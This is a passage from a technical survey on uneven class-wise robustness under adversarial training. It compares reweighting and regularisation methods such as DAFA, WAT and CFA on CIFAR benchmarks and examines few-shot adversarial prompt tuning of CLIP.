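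Tian and colleagues made a similar change by removing a class. They took 200 cat images that an attack had caused the model to classify as dogs, removed all dog images from the training set and retrained. The attack then failed on 119 of the 200 images. Removing any class is likely to help somewhat, and they didn't test whether removing an unrelated class would have helped as much on the same images.

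In another experiment, Tian and colleagues added coloured backgrounds to MNIST digits to make some classes look more alike. Under attack, the adversarially trained model then mostly confused digits with others on the same background, although its clean accuracy hardly changed. Replacing the backgrounds of cat photographs with plain white raised a TRADES model's robust accuracy on cats from 26.2% to 40.3%, and its clean accuracy from 71.0% to 74.2%. Some of the apparent difficulty of cats therefore comes from the backgrounds in the photographs.

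Lee and colleagues support the similarity argument with a version of the two-class model that varies the distance between the centres. They prove that as the distance grows, the harder class's error falls and the gap narrows, with or without an attack. In the one-value example, moving the centres from ±2 to ±3 cuts the robust classifier's gap under attack from 24 points to 7.

With only two classes, however, distance can't produce a gap by itself, because each class is as far from the other, so the theorem still needs unequal spreads. With three classes, distance alone can produce one. Suppose three equally common classes have centres at −2, 0 and 2 and the same standard deviation of 1. The best boundaries are at −1 and 1. The middle class can lose images on both sides, so its clean accuracy is 68%, against 84% for the outer two. Under an attack that can shift each image by up to 0.25, the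 accuracies are 55% and 77%. The best boundaries for attacked images are still at −1 and 1, so the gap grows from 16 to 23 points with no change in the classifier.

On real data, Lee and colleagues trained classifiers to tell birds from deer, horses or trucks. The more distant the other class was, the better the classifier did on birds and the smaller the gap became. Across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, robust accuracy rose with a class's average distance from the others but showed no relationship with the variance within the class. This is evidence against the assumption in Xu and colleagues' model that classes have unequal spread, at least for CIFAR-10. But the distances come from an adversarially trained model, so a class may appear close to the others partly because the model learned it badly.

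### Why an undefended model can look even

The most direct test of what adversarial training adds would be to compare each class's robust accuracy with and without it. This comparison fails at the usual budget of 8/255 because the attack on Xu and colleagues' undefended model succeeded on every image. The classes may still differ in how fragile they are. If attacks succeeded on every cat at 1/255 but needed 3/255 to succeed on every car, both classes would still have zero robust accuracy at 8/255.

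Comparing clean accuracy avoids the zeros, and in Benz and colleagues' figures, adversarial training widens the gap in clean accuracy between classes. But clean accuracy doesn't measure how the classes compare under attack.

A better approach is to measure how large a change each image can withstand. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, define d(x) as the distance from image x to the nearest decision boundary, the point at which the predicted label changes. For class c and any distance τ, they compute

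$$I_c(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of correctly classified images in } c \text{ with } d(x) > \tau}{\text{number of images in } c}$$

Plotting class-wise robust accuracy against the budget τ shows differences that a single large budget would hide. The area under the curve is the average distance from an image to the decision boundary, with misclassified images counted as zero. Nanda and colleagues compare this area between each group and the rest of the data.

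Nobody can compute d(x) exactly for a deep network, so the researchers estimated upper and lower bounds. An attack that finds a small successful change gives an upper bound on the distance, and randomized smoothing gives a lower bound, though for a smoothed version of the model. The researchers applied both methods to five convolutional networks with ordinary training, using five classification tasks that included CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two age-estimation tasks using photos of faces. They grouped images by class and, for the faces, also by gender or race.

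Uneven robustness can arise without adversarial training, since some groups were consistently closer to the decision boundary than others. In one of the face datasets, people aged 40 to 60 were less robust than average in all the networks, and people under 15 were more robust. Nanda and colleagues attribute such consistent differences to the data. For other age groups, the result varied between networks, so the model also matters.

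The measurements are most reliable when there are few classes. The two attacks agreed in 94% of cases on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest. Attacks and smoothing agreed in about 76% of cases on CIFAR-10 but only 54% on CIFAR-100, close to the 50% expected by chance. The measured distances are also in ℓ2, so they don't translate directly into ℓ∞ budgets such as 8/255.

Nanda and colleagues show that undefended networks can be uneven, but they didn't measure the same networks after adversarial training. Comparing curves from before and after adversarial training, for the same architecture and the same small budgets, could show how much the training contributes to the unevenness. In the one-value example, such curves would show an almost even ordinary classifier and a very uneven robust one at a budget of 1. The example can't settle whether real networks behave like this.

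### How both explanations can hold

The evidence fits the view that the data largely determine which classes are weak, while training affects how weak they are. Similarity between classes explains why cats have the lowest accuracy when the other classes are animals and the highest when they are vehicles, but it doesn't explain why Ma and colleagues' model became less accurate on cats when they raised only the training budget.

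How much adversarial training adds to the unevenness depends partly on how one measures the gap. Xu and colleagues found that adversarial training widened the gap in clean error between cats and cars from about 10 percentage points to 29. But both errors roughly tripled, and the ratio of cat error to car error fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7. By that ratio, adversarial training amplified an existing difference without making cats worse relative to cars.

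The theory also connects the two causes. In Lee and colleagues' version of the two-class model, the robust classifier's errors depend on half the distance between the centres minus the budget. Moving the two classes closer together therefore has the same effect as raising the budget for both training and attack. A class with close neighbours behaves as if it faced a stronger attack than the others.

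In the three-class example with a budget of 0.5, training for average robust accuracy alone would abandon the middle class. The ordinary classifier, with boundaries at −1 and 1, has robust accuracies of 38% for the middle class and 69% for each outer class, an average of 59%. A classifier that never predicts the middle class and puts a single boundary at 0 gets 0% and 93%, an average of 62%. No classifier with ordered boundaries has a higher average. The middle class is the obvious one to give up because it has a neighbour on each side, but the ordinary classifier would have kept it at 38%. Real adversarial training minimises a smoother loss, and on CIFAR-10 it leaves robust accuracy on cats well above zero.

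## Whether the weakest class can gain without a loss in the average

Ordinary adversarial training minimises a loss averaged over all images, so a weak class gets no more weight than its share of the images. Early attempts to change this raised worst-class robust accuracy but clearly lowered the average. Several later papers report little or no drop in the average, and some report an increase.

### The objective and a single update

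The most direct change is to minimise the largest of the class-wise robust risks R_k instead of their mean:

$$\min_\theta \max_{k} R_k^{rob}(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{w} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k R_k^{rob}(\theta), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\ \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The two forms are equal because a weighted mean is largest when all the weight is on the largest risk. The second form is easier to use, since the weights can shift gradually during training instead of jumping from one class to another.

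Take a harder class h and an easier class e, and write g for the gradient of each class's risk. A training step of size λ, and its approximate effect on the harder class, are

$$\theta' = \theta - \lambda\,(w_h g_h + w_e g_e), \qquad R_h(\theta') - R_h(\theta) \approx -\lambda\left(w_h \|g_h\|^2 + w_e\, g_h \cdot g_e\right)$$

If the inner product of the two classes' gradients is positive, a small step lowers both risks. If it is negative, the easier class's term raises the harder class's risk, and a larger weight w_h on the harder class offsets that increase.

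The one-value example from the previous section has one parameter, the position of the boundary. Under attack with a budget of 1, average accuracy is highest with the boundary at 0.24. The two classes' gradients are equal and opposite there, so equal weights leave the boundary in place. With a weight of 0.6 on the harder class, a step of size 1 moves the boundary to 0.20, which raises the harder class's robust accuracy by 0.7 points and lowers the easier class's by 0.7. Further steps lead to the second row of this table.

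| Weight on the harder class | Final boundary | Easier class (%) | Harder class (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 77.0 |
| 0.60 | −0.07 | 82.3 | 70.4 | 76.4 |
| 0.67 | −0.33 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| 0.75 | −0.83 | 56.7 | 82.0 | 69.3 |

The weaker class's first gains lower the average less than its later ones. Moving from the first row to the second adds 5.6 points to the weaker class and lowers the average by 0.6. The next 4.4 points lower the average by another 1.6. At a weight of two thirds, the two classes have equal accuracy, which solves the minimax problem. Any more weight makes the easier class the weaker one.

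The average can't rise in this example because the starting boundary already maximises it. Real training doesn't guarantee the highest possible average, because it minimises a smooth loss on the training images, while an evaluator counts errors on test images. New weights might therefore improve both the average and the worst class. How much both can improve depends on how good the original model was.

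### Weights and budgets set by a rule

Benz and colleagues gave each class a weight based on its robust accuracy. Li and Liu tested this method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. Worst-class accuracy rose from 21.7% for TRADES to 29.2%, but average accuracy fell from 48.6% to 40.3%.

Fair Robust Learning (FRL), from Xu and colleagues, fine-tunes an adversarially trained model. When a class's error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, FRL gives that class more weight in the loss, a larger budget in the training attack, or both. In Li and Liu's tests, the version that did both reached a robust accuracy of 45.9% on average and 26.1% in the worst class.

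CFA, from Wei and colleagues, gives each class its own training budget and its own strength of the TRADES penalty. It also averages the model's parameters over many epochs, leaving out those in which the weakest classes do badly. Lee and colleagues measured these parts separately. TRADES alone had a worst-class accuracy of 20.4%. The class-specific settings raised it to 22.6%, adding ordinary parameter averaging raised it to 23.2%, and using selective averaging instead raised it to 27.6%. Most of CFA's gain on the worst class came from the choice of epochs. Average robust accuracy also rose, from 48.9% to 50.8%.

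DAFA, Lee and colleagues' own method, moves weight between similar classes, because attacks mostly turn a weak class into its neighbours. Let p_i(j) be the mean probability that the model gives to class j on attacked images of class i. A low p_i(i) marks a hard class. The weight of class i is

$$W_i = 1 + \lambda \sum_{j \ne i} \Big( \mathbf{1}[p_i(i) < p_j(j)]\; p_i(j)\,p_j(j) \;-\; \mathbf{1}[p_i(i) > p_j(j)]\; p_j(i)\,p_i(i) \Big)$$

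λ scales the changes, and each bracketed condition equals 1 if it holds and 0 if not. Within each pair of classes, the harder one gains exactly what the easier one loses.

Suppose a model gives attacked cats probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.05 for truck. It gives attacked dogs 0.65 for dog, 0.30 for cat and 0.05 for truck, and attacked trucks 0.90 for truck. With λ = 1, cats receive 0.26 of weight from dogs and 0.045 from trucks, and dogs receive 0.045 from trucks. The resulting weights are about 1.31 for cats, 0.79 for dogs and 0.91 for trucks. A rule based only on accuracy would have taken the most weight from trucks, the easiest class, although the model rarely mistakes cats for trucks.

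DAFA calculates the weights once, after 70 of 110 training epochs, and uses them twice in the TRADES loss:

$$L = W_y\, \mathrm{CE}(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le W_y \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image, KL measures the difference between the predictions on the clean and attacked images, and β balances the two. In the example, the budget for cats would rise from 8/255 to about 10.4/255.

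Lee and colleagues tested the two uses on CIFAR-10. Worst-class accuracy rose from 21.3% to 28.1% with the loss weights alone, to 23.6% with the budgets alone, and to 30.5% with both. Using both lowered the average from 49.8% to 49.1%. Raising λ to 1.5 increased worst-class accuracy to 32.0% but lowered the average to 48.4%. At λ = 2, both accuracies were lower than at λ = 1.5, much as in the last row of the two-class table.

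The larger budgets are risky outside TRADES. With ordinary PGD training, changing only the budgets lowered worst-class accuracy from 18.3% to 15.2%. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because PGD training uses no clean images, so the model can assign the region around a weak class's unmodified images to other classes. Changing only the loss weights raised worst-class accuracy to 25.5%, with almost no change in the average.

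### Weights learned during training

WAT replaces such rules with a procedure from game theory. Li and Liu treat the minimax problem as a repeated game in which one side trains the model and the other assigns the weights. After each epoch t, the training program measures the TRADES loss of every class on a validation set, including its attacked images. The next weights follow a formula called Hedge:

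$$w_k^{t} = \frac{\exp\left(\eta \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} L_k^{val}(f^i)\right)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}\exp\left(\eta \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} L_j^{val}(f^i)\right)}, \qquad f^{t} = f^{t-1} - \lambda \sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k^t\, \nabla L_k^{tr}(f^{t-1})$$

Index 0 stands for the loss over all classes together, so some weight can stay on the ordinary objective. Hedge is a "no-regret" procedure, meaning that over many rounds its choices do almost as well as the best single choice in hindsight. Here, that single choice is the class with the largest total loss, picked every round.

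The setting η controls how quickly the weights separate. The ratio of two classes' weights is e raised to η times the difference in their accumulated losses. If one class's loss is 0.5 higher in every epoch and η = 0.1, its weight is 2.7 times the other's after 20 epochs and 148 times after 100. With η = 0.01, the ratio after 100 epochs is only 1.6. In practice, extra weight lowers the weak class's loss and so slows the divergence. Li and Liu's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack show the effect of η:

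| Training | Average (%) | Worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.6 | 21.7 |
| WAT, η = 0.01 | 47.7 | 22.6 |
| WAT, η = 0.05 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| WAT, η = 0.1 | 46.0 | 30.1 |
| WAT, η = 0.5 | 44.0 | 31.1 |

Raising η from 0.01 to 0.05 increases worst-class accuracy by 5.5 points and lowers average accuracy by 0.6 points. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increases worst-class accuracy by 1 point and lowers average accuracy by 2.1 points.

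Li and Liu also set the weight of the weakest class by hand. When they raised it from 0.05 to 0.15, worst-class accuracy increased by 23.1% and the average fell by only 0.09%. Equal weighting would give each of the ten classes 0.10, so the weakest class was underweighted at the start, and part of the gain comes from correcting that. At a weight of 0.25, both worst-class and average accuracy were lower than at 0.15.

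WAT comes with a theorem. Let M be the weighted validation loss, with the weights that Hedge chose, averaged over all T epochs of training. For losses between 0 and 1, and under a further condition on how the losses vary between epochs, every class k satisfies

$$\min_{t \le T} L_k^{val}(f^t) \;\le\; M + \frac{\ln(K+1)}{\eta T}$$

With ten classes, 100 epochs and η = 0.1, the last term is 0.24. But the left-hand side uses the best epoch for each class separately. If two classes have losses of 0.1 and 0.9 in one epoch, and 0.9 and 0.1 in the next, the left-hand side is 0.1 for both classes, although the worst-class loss is 0.9 in both epochs. The theorem therefore doesn't bound the worst-class loss of any single model, and the case for WAT depends on its experiments.

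Class focused online learning (CFOL), from Pethick and colleagues, applies a similar idea to sampling. It draws training images more often from classes with a high loss and updates the sampling probabilities during training.

Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning (FAAL), a method from 2024, uses convex optimisation to find the class weights that maximise the current loss within a set distance of equal weights. It can fine-tune an existing robust model in two epochs.

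Zhi and colleagues take a similar approach in their method CODAT but measure the distance differently, which lets them write down the solution. With R̄ for the mean class risk and SD for the standard deviation across classes,

$$\max_w \sum_k w_k R_k = \bar R + \sqrt{\eta}\,\mathrm{SD}(R), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{K}\left(1+\sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\mathrm{SD}(R)}\right)$$

CODAT thus minimises the mean risk plus a multiple of the spread. At η = 0.25, a class whose risk is two standard deviations above the mean gets twice the normal weight. A class whose risk is more than 1/√η standard deviations below the mean gets a negative weight, so a training step would raise its loss. With ten classes, this is impossible only if η ≤ 1/9. Zhi and colleagues typically choose η below 1, so it could happen in their setting.

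### Penalising the confusion matrix

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* that the weakest class on the training images may not be the weakest on the test images, which is a further difficulty for any method that sets weights from training images. After fine-tuning with FRL or FAAL, the weak classes in the two sets matched even less. Jin and colleagues therefore avoid explicit class weights and instead penalise the overall pattern of errors.

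Their starting point is the robust confusion matrix C. Entry C_ij is the share of attacked images of class j that the model labels i, and the diagonal is zero. The entries in column j add up to the robust error of class j, so the largest column sum, written ‖C‖₁, is the worst-class robust error. The spectral norm ‖C‖₂ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Jin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

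$$\|C_{\mathcal{D}'}\|_1 \;\le\; \nu\,\|C_{\mathcal{S}',\gamma}\|_2 + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\nu^2 K}{(m-8K)\,\gamma^2}\left[\Phi + \ln\frac{nm}{\delta}\right]}\right)$$

The left-hand side is the worst-class robust error on new data. The matrix on the right is computed from attacked training images, and an image also counts as an error if the correct class leads by γ or less. The smallest class has m training images, the network has n layers, and Φ grows with the size of the network's weights.

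The proof relates the largest column sum to the spectral norm by a factor ν, which is at most √K, or about 3.2 for ten classes. Jin and colleagues generated a million random ten-class matrices and found an average ν of 1.06 and a maximum of 1.16. However, random matrices tend to have similar errors in every class. If only one class has errors and they are spread evenly over the other nine labels, the column sum is three times the spectral norm. The spectral norm is a poorer guide to the worst class when errors are concentrated in that class. It works better when the model confuses a group of classes with each other, such as the animals in CIFAR-10.

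The bound also requires m to be greater than 8K. CIFAR-10 easily meets this condition, with 5,000 training images per class against a minimum of 80, but CIFAR-100 fails it, with 500 against 800. The proof covers ℓ2 attacks on plain feedforward networks, while most of the experiments use ℓ∞ attacks on networks with a more complex structure. Φ also contains the product of the squared spectral norms of all the layers, which is usually very large in deep networks. These limits make the bound more useful as a reason to try the penalty than as a guarantee for a trained model.

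The penalty requires a gradient, but the entries of C are counts and don't change smoothly with the model's parameters. However, the effect of entry C_ij on the spectral norm is easy to calculate as u_i v_j, where u and v are the left and right singular vectors for the largest singular value. Jin and colleagues multiply this effect by the gradient of a smooth loss on the class-j images that the model labels i. The penalty therefore acts most strongly on the largest cluster of mutual confusions. Like DAFA, it works on pairs of classes, but it requires no separate rule for moving weight from one to the other.

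Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a wide network, WRN-34-10, on CIFAR-10, one trained with TRADES and the other with TRADES-AWP, a stronger method that also perturbs the model's weights during training. They fine-tuned for 80 epochs with FRL and for two with the other methods. All the figures are for AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Fine-tuning | TRADES: average (%) | TRADES: worst class (%) | TRADES-AWP: average (%) | TRADES-AWP: worst class (%) |
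|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 23.2 | 56.2 | 25.8 |
| FRL, tolerance 0.05 | 50.0 | 35.4 | 46.5 | 27.7 |
| FAAL, version with AWP | 52.5 | 35.4 | 53.9 | 37.0 |
| Jin and colleagues, γ = 0 | 53.5 | 36.3 | 54.7 | 37.0 |
| Jin and colleagues, γ = 0.1 | 53.4 | 35.6 | 54.5 | 37.6 |

The penalty raised both worst-class and average robust accuracy for the TRADES model. For the TRADES-AWP model, it raised worst-class accuracy by 11 to 12 points but lowered the average by about 1.5. This is consistent with the idea that a gain in the average depends on how much room for improvement the original training left.

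Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned stronger CIFAR-10 models that other researchers had trained with a million generated images. With γ = 0, a WRN-28-10 network's average stayed at 61.0% to 61.1% while its worst class rose from 33.8% to 36.3%. For a larger network, WRN-70-16, the average fell from 63.3% to 63.0% and the worst class rose from 35.1% to 38.6%. With γ = 0.1, the larger network's worst class reached 39.3% at an average of 62.7%, the highest worst-class result among the methods compared here at this budget. The gains are smaller than for TRADES, but the average fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

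### Labels that differ by class

Zhao and colleagues changed the labels rather than the class weights. In ordinary training, the label gives the correct class a probability of 1. A soft label lowers that probability slightly and divides the remainder among the other classes, which weakens the training signal. They first lowered the correct label's probability by 0.2 for every class, then tried lowering it by 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones instead. Under PGD, accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average went from 52.1% to 52.4%.

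The full method, ABSLD, takes its soft labels from a larger robust model, the teacher. When the smaller model's loss on a class is above average, ABSLD sharpens the teacher's labels for that class. The fair comparison is with RSLAD, which also learns from a teacher but treats all classes alike. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, worst-class accuracy rose from 25.5% with RSLAD to 31.0% with ABSLD, and the average fell from 51.3% to 50.3%.

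*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (November 2026) suggests that a method can help weak classes without singling them out. It proposes DPLS, which regularises individual training images that are hard to learn. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 into five easy and five hard classes and found that robust accuracy rose in both groups. This is less direct evidence than a gain in worst-class accuracy, because an average over five hard classes can still hide a weak one.

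### Whether the gains hold under AutoAttack

Papers disagree about how much average accuracy is lost partly because they use different attacks. The next table shows how each method changed the results of its own baseline on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Within a row, the models before and after have the same architecture, and each pair of figures uses the same attack. The last two rows are for WRN-34-10 and the others are for ResNet-18.

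| Method and baseline | Average, PGD (points) | Average, AutoAttack (points) | Worst class, PGD (points) | Worst class, AutoAttack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFOL, from PGD training | −2.1 | −4.0 | +10.3 | +3.3 |
| CODAT, from PGD training | +1.0 | −0.4 | +15.3 | +13.5 |
| WAT (η = 0.1), from TRADES | −2.6 | −2.6 | +11.4 | +8.4 |
| ABSLD, from RSLAD | +0.5 | −1.0 | +8.0 | +5.5 |
| Jin and colleagues (γ = 0), from TRADES | +2.5 | +1.0 | +17.5 | +13.1 |
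| Jin and colleagues (γ = 0), from TRADES-AWP | −0.1 | −1.5 | +15.3 | +11.2 |

In every row, the worst class gains less under AutoAttack than under PGD. CFOL loses about two thirds of its gain. CODAT and ABSLD raise the average under PGD but lower it under AutoAttack. ABSLD's soft labels may partly explain its result, since they can flatten the model's probabilities and plain PGD works less well on flat outputs. Under AutoAttack, only Jin and colleagues' fine-tuning of TRADES raises both worst-class and average accuracy.

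### Whether they hold with equal checkpoint selection

Worst-class accuracy can swing widely between neighbouring epochs, so the rule for choosing a checkpoint matters. Lee and colleagues average results over the last five epochs of three training runs. Zhao and colleagues choose, for every method, the checkpoint with the highest mean of average and worst-class accuracy. Both groups trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with perturbations of about 8/255. Lee and colleagues used Adaptive Auto Attack, a faster alternative to AutoAttack, so the figures are best compared within each study.

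| Method | Lee: average (%) | Lee: worst class (%) | Zhao: average (%) | Zhao: worst class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.8 | 21.3 | 48.2 | 25.9 |
| FRL | 47.6 | 26.5 | 46.5 | 28.1 |
| CFA | 48.3 | 27.0 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| WAT | 47.0 | 28.8 | 46.0 | 29.5 |
| DAFA | 49.1 | 30.5 | 48.1 | 29.0 |

The fairness methods reach similar worst-class accuracy in both studies. The results differ mainly in the TRADES baseline, which is 21.3% in one and 25.9% in the other. DAFA's advantage over TRADES therefore shrinks from 9.2 points to 3.1, and WAT's from 7.5 to 3.6. The studies also differ in their training schedules, but the pattern suggests that careful checkpoint selection alone can produce part of the gain reported for these methods.

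For models trained from scratch, Jin and colleagues report each method's best AutoAttack results, which favours methods whose worst-class accuracy fluctuates the most. On CIFAR-10, their penalty reached 49.9% on average and 33.8% in the worst class, against 49.1% and 20.7% for TRADES. The FAAL version built on TRADES had almost the same worst-class accuracy, 33.6%, and averaged 48.5%. The penalty's clearest advantage over FAAL is therefore its higher average.

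The best evidence for a gain without a loss comes from another of Lee and colleagues' experiments, which compared TRADES with and without DAFA on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They averaged the model's parameters over training to reduce the swings between epochs. Average robust accuracy was 50.6% in both cases, while worst-class accuracy rose from 22.2% to 30.0% with DAFA. These figures come from three training runs and a strong attack, and they don't depend on choosing a favorable epoch. On a wider network without parameter averaging, DAFA raised worst-class accuracy by 8 points and lowered the average by 1 point.

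### Much weaker results on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 offers far less support. Zhao and colleagues measured the worst 10% of classes there under AutoAttack, with the same checkpoint rule for every method:

| Method | ResNet-18: average (%) | ResNet-18: worst 10% (%) | MobileNet-v2: average (%) | MobileNet-v2: worst 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 23.6 | 3.2 | 24.4 | 3.2 |
| CFA | 25.8 | 4.9 | 23.8 | 3.2 |
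| WAT | 17.5 | 3.8 | 18.0 | 3.5 |
| DAFA | 25.2 | 4.0 | 21.8 | 2.3 |
| RSLAD | 26.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 3.3 |
| ABSLD | 25.4 | 5.6 | 24.6 | 6.7 |

With ResNet-18, CFA and DAFA improve on TRADES in both weakest-class and average accuracy. Neither improves both with MobileNet-v2, where DAFA is worse than TRADES on both measures. WAT gains less than 1 point in the weakest classes and loses about 6 points of average accuracy. ABSLD has the largest weakest-class gain with both networks, but its average accuracy is 1.1 and 1.8 points lower than RSLAD's.

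Gains in the single worst class are even harder to interpret. In Lee and colleagues' tests, DAFA raised worst-class accuracy from 1.3% to 2.3%, or about one more correct image out of 100, and the variation between checkpoints was nearly as large. Jin and colleagues' penalty raised it from 1% to between 3% and 4%, and raised the average by more than a point. On Tiny-ImageNet, they started from a model with a worst-class accuracy of zero and reached 2% with γ = 0 and 4% with γ = 0.1. Each class has 50 test images, so these figures correspond to one and two correct images.

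## Why few-shot tasks on vision-language models leave some class near zero

The training methods in the previous section used 500 images of every CIFAR-100 class, and the resulting models still classified only a few attacked test images correctly in the weakest class. Few-shot tasks provide only 1 to 16 labelled images per class. Researchers who study robustness in such tasks mostly adapt CLIP and report one average per dataset. There appears to be no published measurement of worst-class accuracy under PGD in this setting. Shah and colleagues list FRL, CFA and WAT among the main work on class-wise robustness, but researchers developed all three on ordinary image classifiers. The claim that few-shot CLIP models often have a class near zero is therefore an inference, based mainly on dataset averages under attack and class-wise accuracy without an attack.

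### The few-shot protocol

In *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) adapt CLIP to a dataset using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 training images ("shots") from each class. They train for ten epochs, attacking the images with two PGD steps at 1/255, and then test with PGD-100 at the same budget. They repeat each experiment with three random seeds.

The protocol covers 11 datasets. Six of them contain general objects (ImageNet and Caltech101), textures (DTD), scenes (SUN397), human actions (UCF101) and satellite images (EuroSAT). The other five are fine-grained, meaning that their classes are varieties of one kind of thing: aircraft (FGVC-Aircraft), cars (StanfordCars), pets (OxfordPets), flowers (Flowers102) and dishes (Food101).

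The small training sets save much computing time. Sixteen shots per class are 1.25% of ImageNet's training images. Zhou and colleagues' method took 0.71 days on one graphics card with this subset, while an earlier method took 49.9 days with all of ImageNet.

### How adversarial prompt tuning and AdvCLIP-LoRA adapt the model

Adversarial prompt tuning leaves CLIP's two encoders unchanged. In its simplest form, it replaces the words "A photo of a" with a few learned vectors v, which stand before every class name. The text encoder turns the vectors and the name of class c into the text embedding t_c(v). Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, give the objective, which in this report's notation is

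$$\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{ce}\big(x+\delta,\, t(v),\, y\big)\right]$$

This is ordinary adversarial training with v in place of the network's parameters. All the classes share v, so training can't move one class's text embedding without moving the others.

Variants differ in where they put the learned vectors. AdvTP puts them in the text, AdvVP among the image patches, and AdvVLP in both. AdvMaPLe also uses both but computes the image vectors from the text vectors. FAP, Zhou and colleagues' own method, computes the text vectors from the image vectors and trains with a relative of the TRADES loss:

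$$L = \mathrm{CE}(x,y) + \lambda\,\big(\cos(z,\tilde z)+1\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\,p(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here x̃ is the attacked image, z and z̃ are the clean and attacked image embeddings, and p gives the class probabilities. The KL term works as in TRADES, and the cosine factor lowers the loss when the two embeddings are further apart. Zhou and colleagues added this factor because, without it, the model could lower its loss by making the training attacks too weak to learn much from.

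AdvCLIP-LoRA, from Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, changes the encoders themselves. It adds to each weight matrix W₀ the product of two thin matrices and trains only those:

$$\min_{A,B}\; \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; f(W_0+BA,\;\delta)$$

Ghiasvand and colleagues use a rank of 2, so a 768 × 768 matrix with 589,824 weights needs only 3,072 trained values. The algorithm updates the perturbation τ times before each update of A and B, and a larger τ makes the training attack stronger.

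### A class that fails without an attack

If a model never recognises a class in unmodified images, its robust accuracy on that class is zero too, because the first section's definition counts an image as robust (r_i = 1) only if the model also classifies the unmodified version correctly (c_i = 1):

$$r_i \le c_i \ \text{for every } i, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad A_k^{rob} \le A_k^{clean} \ \text{for every class } k$$

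Published tables can violate this limit if the evaluator scores only the final attacked image. In Zhou and colleagues' results, AdvVLP with 16 shots on EuroSAT averages 15.5% accuracy on clean images and 17.3% under PGD-100, which is impossible under the definition above. The likely explanation is that PGD pushed some misclassified images to their correct labels and the evaluation counted them as robust.

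Some classes fail completely even on clean images. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, tested CLIP on ImageNet with bare class names as text. Its overall accuracy was 64.1%, but it got every image wrong in ten classes. Lin's 2026 result for CIFAR-100, described earlier, still has a class at zero, with an average of 67%.

Shao and colleagues tested 10 of the 11 few-shot datasets. The next table compares their zero-shot results (CLIP without adaptation, using the template "A photo of a {label}") with Zhou and colleagues' 16-shot results for FAP. The zero-shot model is ViT-B/16, whose image encoder splits images into 16-pixel patches. FAP uses ViT-B/32, with 32-pixel patches, so small differences between the clean averages mean little.

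| Dataset | Zero-shot, clean average (%) | Zero-shot, clean worst class (%) | FAP, clean average (%) | FAP, PGD-100 average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 87.7 | 0 | 91.1 | 67.3 |
| Flowers102 | 67.2 | 0 | 86.3 | 61.5 |
| OxfordPets | 88.1 | 0 | 81.9 | 41.0 |
| EuroSAT | 50.2 | 0.03 | 81.7 | 39.7 |
| UCF101 | – | – | 65.7 | 32.8 |
| DTD | 42.8 | 0 | 55.2 | 31.3 |
| SUN397 | 60.3 | 0 | 62.4 | 30.3 |
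| Food101 | 88.4 | 51.2 | 64.0 | 26.7 |
| ImageNet | 66.8 | 0 | 52.5 | 22.9 |
| StanfordCars | 63.5 | 0 | 54.2 | 19.2 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 23.9 | 0 | 23.5 | 8.0 |

Zero-shot CLIP has at least one class with zero accuracy on eight of the ten datasets before any attack. Some of these zeros depend on the wording of the prompt. When Shao and colleagues combined several prompt templates written for each dataset, worst-class accuracy rose from zero to 31.8% on OxfordPets and 17.2% on Caltech101, but stayed at zero on the other six.

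Few-shot training can also improve such classes. The 20 weakest flower classes averaged 2.0% in the zero-shot test. If they had stayed there, perfect accuracy on the other 82 would give an overall average of about 81%, assuming classes of equal size. FAP reached 86.3%, so it probably improved at least some of them. There is less reason to expect this on FGVC-Aircraft, where the 20 weakest classes averaged 0.15% in the zero-shot test and FAP's clean average is no higher than zero-shot CLIP's. Several aircraft classes probably remain at or near zero on clean images after tuning, and their robust accuracy would then be at or near zero too.

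Tuning can also reduce a class's accuracy to zero. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained on half of each dataset's classes and tested on both halves. On the 50 aircraft classes it had not seen, AdvVP scored 2.00% both on clean images and under attack, with a standard deviation of 0.00 across the three runs in each case. A model that gives every image the same label would score almost exactly 2%, because it gets one class in 50 entirely right. AdvVP had therefore probably collapsed to a single label on this test, which would leave 49 classes at zero with or without an attack.

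### A low average limits the weakest class

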